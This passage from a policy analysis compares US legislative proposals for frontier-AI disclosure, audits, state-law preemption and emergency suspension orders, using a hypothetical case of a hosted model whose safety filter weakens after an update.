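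Auditors would see far more than officials would. A developer would have to give them timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. For the annual audit, the developer could require auditors to read records on its premises and take no copies. It could impose only narrow restrictions on a licensed verifier, and the verifier would have to describe any material restriction in its report. The verifier would send that report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The current agreements for embedded assessors contain no such guarantee.

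Fines could reach $1 million for each violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that withheld a report for 90 days could owe $90 million. California's law has the same maximum per violation but does not count each day separately.

The bill does not require developers to give the government code or weights. The closest provision lets officials see the material that supports a verifier's report, which might include code if the verifier had relied on it. This provision is not among those that carry the daily fine, so a developer that refused to show officials the material would face only a court order to comply, whereas one that denied its verifier access could be fined.

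Officials might also wait two years for the first report, even if licensing took no time. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire one, and the first report could come six months after that.

### The bill's status and its effect on state laws

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan is now reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors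 will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

The main disagreement is over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal rules would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state attorney general could still request the incident reports and quarterly summaries, and sue for the fines. States could also keep their own rules for the AI they buy, so California could still demand documents as a customer.

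On 19 November Trahan published a summary of changes that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stronger state laws stand. Trahan had not published the text of the changes by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, take the same approach to state law in their outline for a SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes that bill as forthcoming.

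### Proposals that reach the model itself

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed much deeper disclosure in September 2025. Their bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. The developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to provide, on request, whatever the programme needed, which could include:

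- the model's code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights;
- the software that runs it;
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

A developer that did not comply could not release the model and would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The duty would apply to models that a company had trained but not released, which the EU's rules do not clearly cover. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the law passing, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis from a research institute that warns about superintelligent AI, supports that requirement because it would push Congress to act.

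The bill is short and lacks provisions that such a broad power needs. It sets no deadline for answering a request and no rules for storing the weights, although it does provide for classified testing. A developer could also argue that a particular dataset was not "necessary" for the programme.

A newer House bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to models before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline,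 the developer could release the model. The process would also apply to substantial modifications of a model already in use.

### Government examiners and quarterly filings

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that federal teams test developers' AI models and that a separate federal team examine each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The framework covers developers that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

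Under ARI's proposal, private verifiers could eventually help check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but the government would always judge whether the framework is adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a licensed private verifier would judge adequacy, using methods that officials had approved in advance.

Developers would also file confidential reports every three months on how far they had automated their own research. ARI borrowed the idea from the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that a person had examined. Developers would have four business days to report a major change. Officials could compare these figures from one quarter to the next, which they cannot do with a general statement that humans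 remain in control, but they would still need the underlying logs to check the figures.

The ARI framework is a policy outline, so it leaves many details to whoever drafts the law. It would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### How much of the 2024 reporting scheme governments have adopted

Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers report confidentially to government and share safety information more widely, with independent experts and other developers.

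Governments have since adopted much of the first half. The EU's AI Office can obtain confidential details of a model's design and training, and California receives summaries of the risks from internal use. Governments have made less progress on the second half. Outside experts see confidential material mainly under agreements they negotiate with each company, and the new laws concentrate on reports to officials and the public. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed experts a legal right of access but would not set up an information exchange between developers. A developer that discovered a way round a common type of filter would have no duty under the bill to warn its competitors.

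### A model whose safeguards have weakened

Suppose a federal agency uses a model hosted by a very large developer and tests it with the same 200 requests for help attacking computer networks. The model refuses 196 of them in May, but only 168 after an update in June. Chance alone would almost never produce such a large drop. To find the cause, an investigator would need the filter settings from before and after the update, a record of what else changed, the developer's own test results and, ideally, both versions of the model.

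| Proposal | What officials would already hold | What they could demand | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The report from the model's release; a verifier's report up to six months old | A special assessment, and the material behind the verifier's reports | No deadline for the assessment; the verifier has seven days to report a problem once it has reached certain conclusions |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Results of earlier government tests | Code, weights, data and training details | No deadline, but fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing |
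| American AI Security Act | Information from the review before release | A review before a substantial update goes into use | 30 days, or 60 with an extension |
| ARI framework | The published safety framework, test results and findings of earlier examinations | An examination for cause | No stated deadline, but examiners already know the company |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer might not have to report the June update. A new report is due only after a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how the model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Adding a feature could qualify, but a quiet adjustment to a filter might not. The weaker filter would not count as a critical safety incident either, unless it led to serious harm. Nor would the change appear in the quarterly summary, which covers only internal use.

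The agency could tell the Under Secretary, who could order a special assessment. If the verifier concluded that its earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department and the developer. The developer would then have up to 21 days to send the department its response and the verifier's opinion of it. Officials could therefore have a plan for repairs within 28 days of the verifier's conclusion, but the bill does not limit how long the verifier may take to reach that conclusion. A developer below the very large category might have no licensed verifier, only an auditor who visits once a year.

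ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but that would not clearly cover an employee who knew that someone had weakened a filter before it caused any harm.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give investigators the best evidence. The Energy Department could obtain the weights and the filter code, run the 200 requests with the filter on and off, and find out whether the filter or the model had changed. It could compare the old and new versions directly only if the developer had kept the old one. Neither bill expressly requires developers to keep old versions of a model, nor does the ARI framework. Requiring developers to keep each released version for a year or two would use some storage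 but make this kind of investigation much easier.

The American AI Security Act might reveal the problem before the agency found it, but only if the update counted as substantial. A review of 30 days or more would also give developers a reason to describe changes as minor. Under the ARI framework, an incident report from the developer or a complaint from a whistleblower could trigger an examination, and resident examiners could probably start quickly. The quarterly filings would help little because they cover automated research. Under the scheme proposed by Kolt and colleagues, officials would have the developer's latest account of its safeguards, but they would need legal power from another source to ask for more.

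In every case, only a regulator or a security agency can demand evidence, so the agency that noticed the problem would have to persuade one of them to investigate. If that agency bought the model under the new federal purchasing clause, the contractor must already report weaker safeguards within seven days. The agency should send its test results to the contractor first and to the regulator the same day.

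### Objections and replies

Industry's main argument about cost concerns conflicting state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate supports a single national rule but is of little use for judging what a disclosure rule would cost. The direct cost of audits looks small. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top category spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI on average, so an audit costing $5 million a year would add about 0.15%. Staff time and delayed releases could cost more, especially if models had to be reviewed before release.

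**Smaller firms** could suffer more than large ones from the same paperwork. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that the duties increase with the size of the developer, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of them, Scott Franklin, as saying the bill covers only a handful of companies. That is true of the heaviest duties. But the bill counts the compute from a model's original training as well as any later fine-tuning, so a small company that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model might be classed as a frontier developer. Congress could avoid this by counting only the compute the company itself used.

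The risk of theft is a weak objection to the FRONTIER Act, which gives officials mostly reports. Only staff who need to know can see the confidential reports on incidents and risks. The objection is stronger against the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which covers model weights. Its supporters can point out that the Energy Department already guards nuclear secrets, but the bill should specify where the weights would be kept or let officials examine them at the developer's site.

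The shortage of expert staff is harder to answer. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office responsible for the whole FRONTIER Act rests on one line in the definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks, verifiers and modifications. The bill would charge large developers fees, but only to fund a register of those developers.

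The sponsors propose to get around this shortage by licensing private verifiers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends this approach, arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet and someone has to develop them fast. Gottheimer replies that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. ARI agrees that there is no healthy market for verification today, and expects that government can maintain deep expertise but perhaps not examine every developer continuously. Licensing would therefore move the shortage to the private sector at first, and officials would still need enough experts of their own to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

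The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a blueprint for federal rules because its audits and risk evaluations rely on methods that nobody has developed. This is a good reason to be cautious about certifying a model as safe, but a weaker reason to delay disclosure, because a developer can hand over its version history, filter settings and raw test results now for analysis with better methods later.

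Any law based on a compute threshold ages quickly, because more efficient training lets developers build equally capable models with less compute. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall outside the law until Congress amended it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows a new definition, but only if Congress approves it. ARI's proposal handles this better, with regular reviews of the threshold and an eventual move to a definition based on what models can do.

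State rules could also become out of date, or fill gaps that a federal law leaves. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit came from an earlier draft package. The ban in the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date, which makes the objection stronger.

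Some critics worry mainly about what officials would do with the information. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a government with broad discretion could shut down models made by companies it dislikes, and predicts that President Trump's veto would block heavy regulation. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with limited court review until the order became final. A draft bill from Anthropic would instead require the department to ask a federal judge before suspending a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Congress could also require disclosure without creating any power to suspend models, since officials do not need that power to read developers' reports.

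### Whether any proposal provides for maintenance

None of these proposals would give an agency the means to maintain a model without its developer. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest, because it covers most of the material a team would need to rebuild a model, but the Energy Department could request that material only for its testing programme. The bill gives no other agency a copy or a licence to use one, and the programme would end after seven years.

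The FRONTIER Act and the ARI framework would mostly give officials reports. A verifier's report might warn an agency that a safety filter no longer works, if the Commerce Department passed the warning on, but it would not contain the examples needed to retrain the filter.

Some of the proposals would give agencies another reason to plan for losing a model. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The first order could last 45 days, and later ones 90 days each. The Secretary could limit an order to certain users or purposes to exempt government services, but the bill does not require this. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. An agency that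 relied on a hosted model could lose it the day an order took effect, even if the developer was still in business and willing to supply it.

Requirements to disclose the documentation needed for maintenance fit better in purchasing law. The military right-to-repair proposals would do more for maintenance than any of the AI safety bills, even though they probably leave a gap for commercial models.
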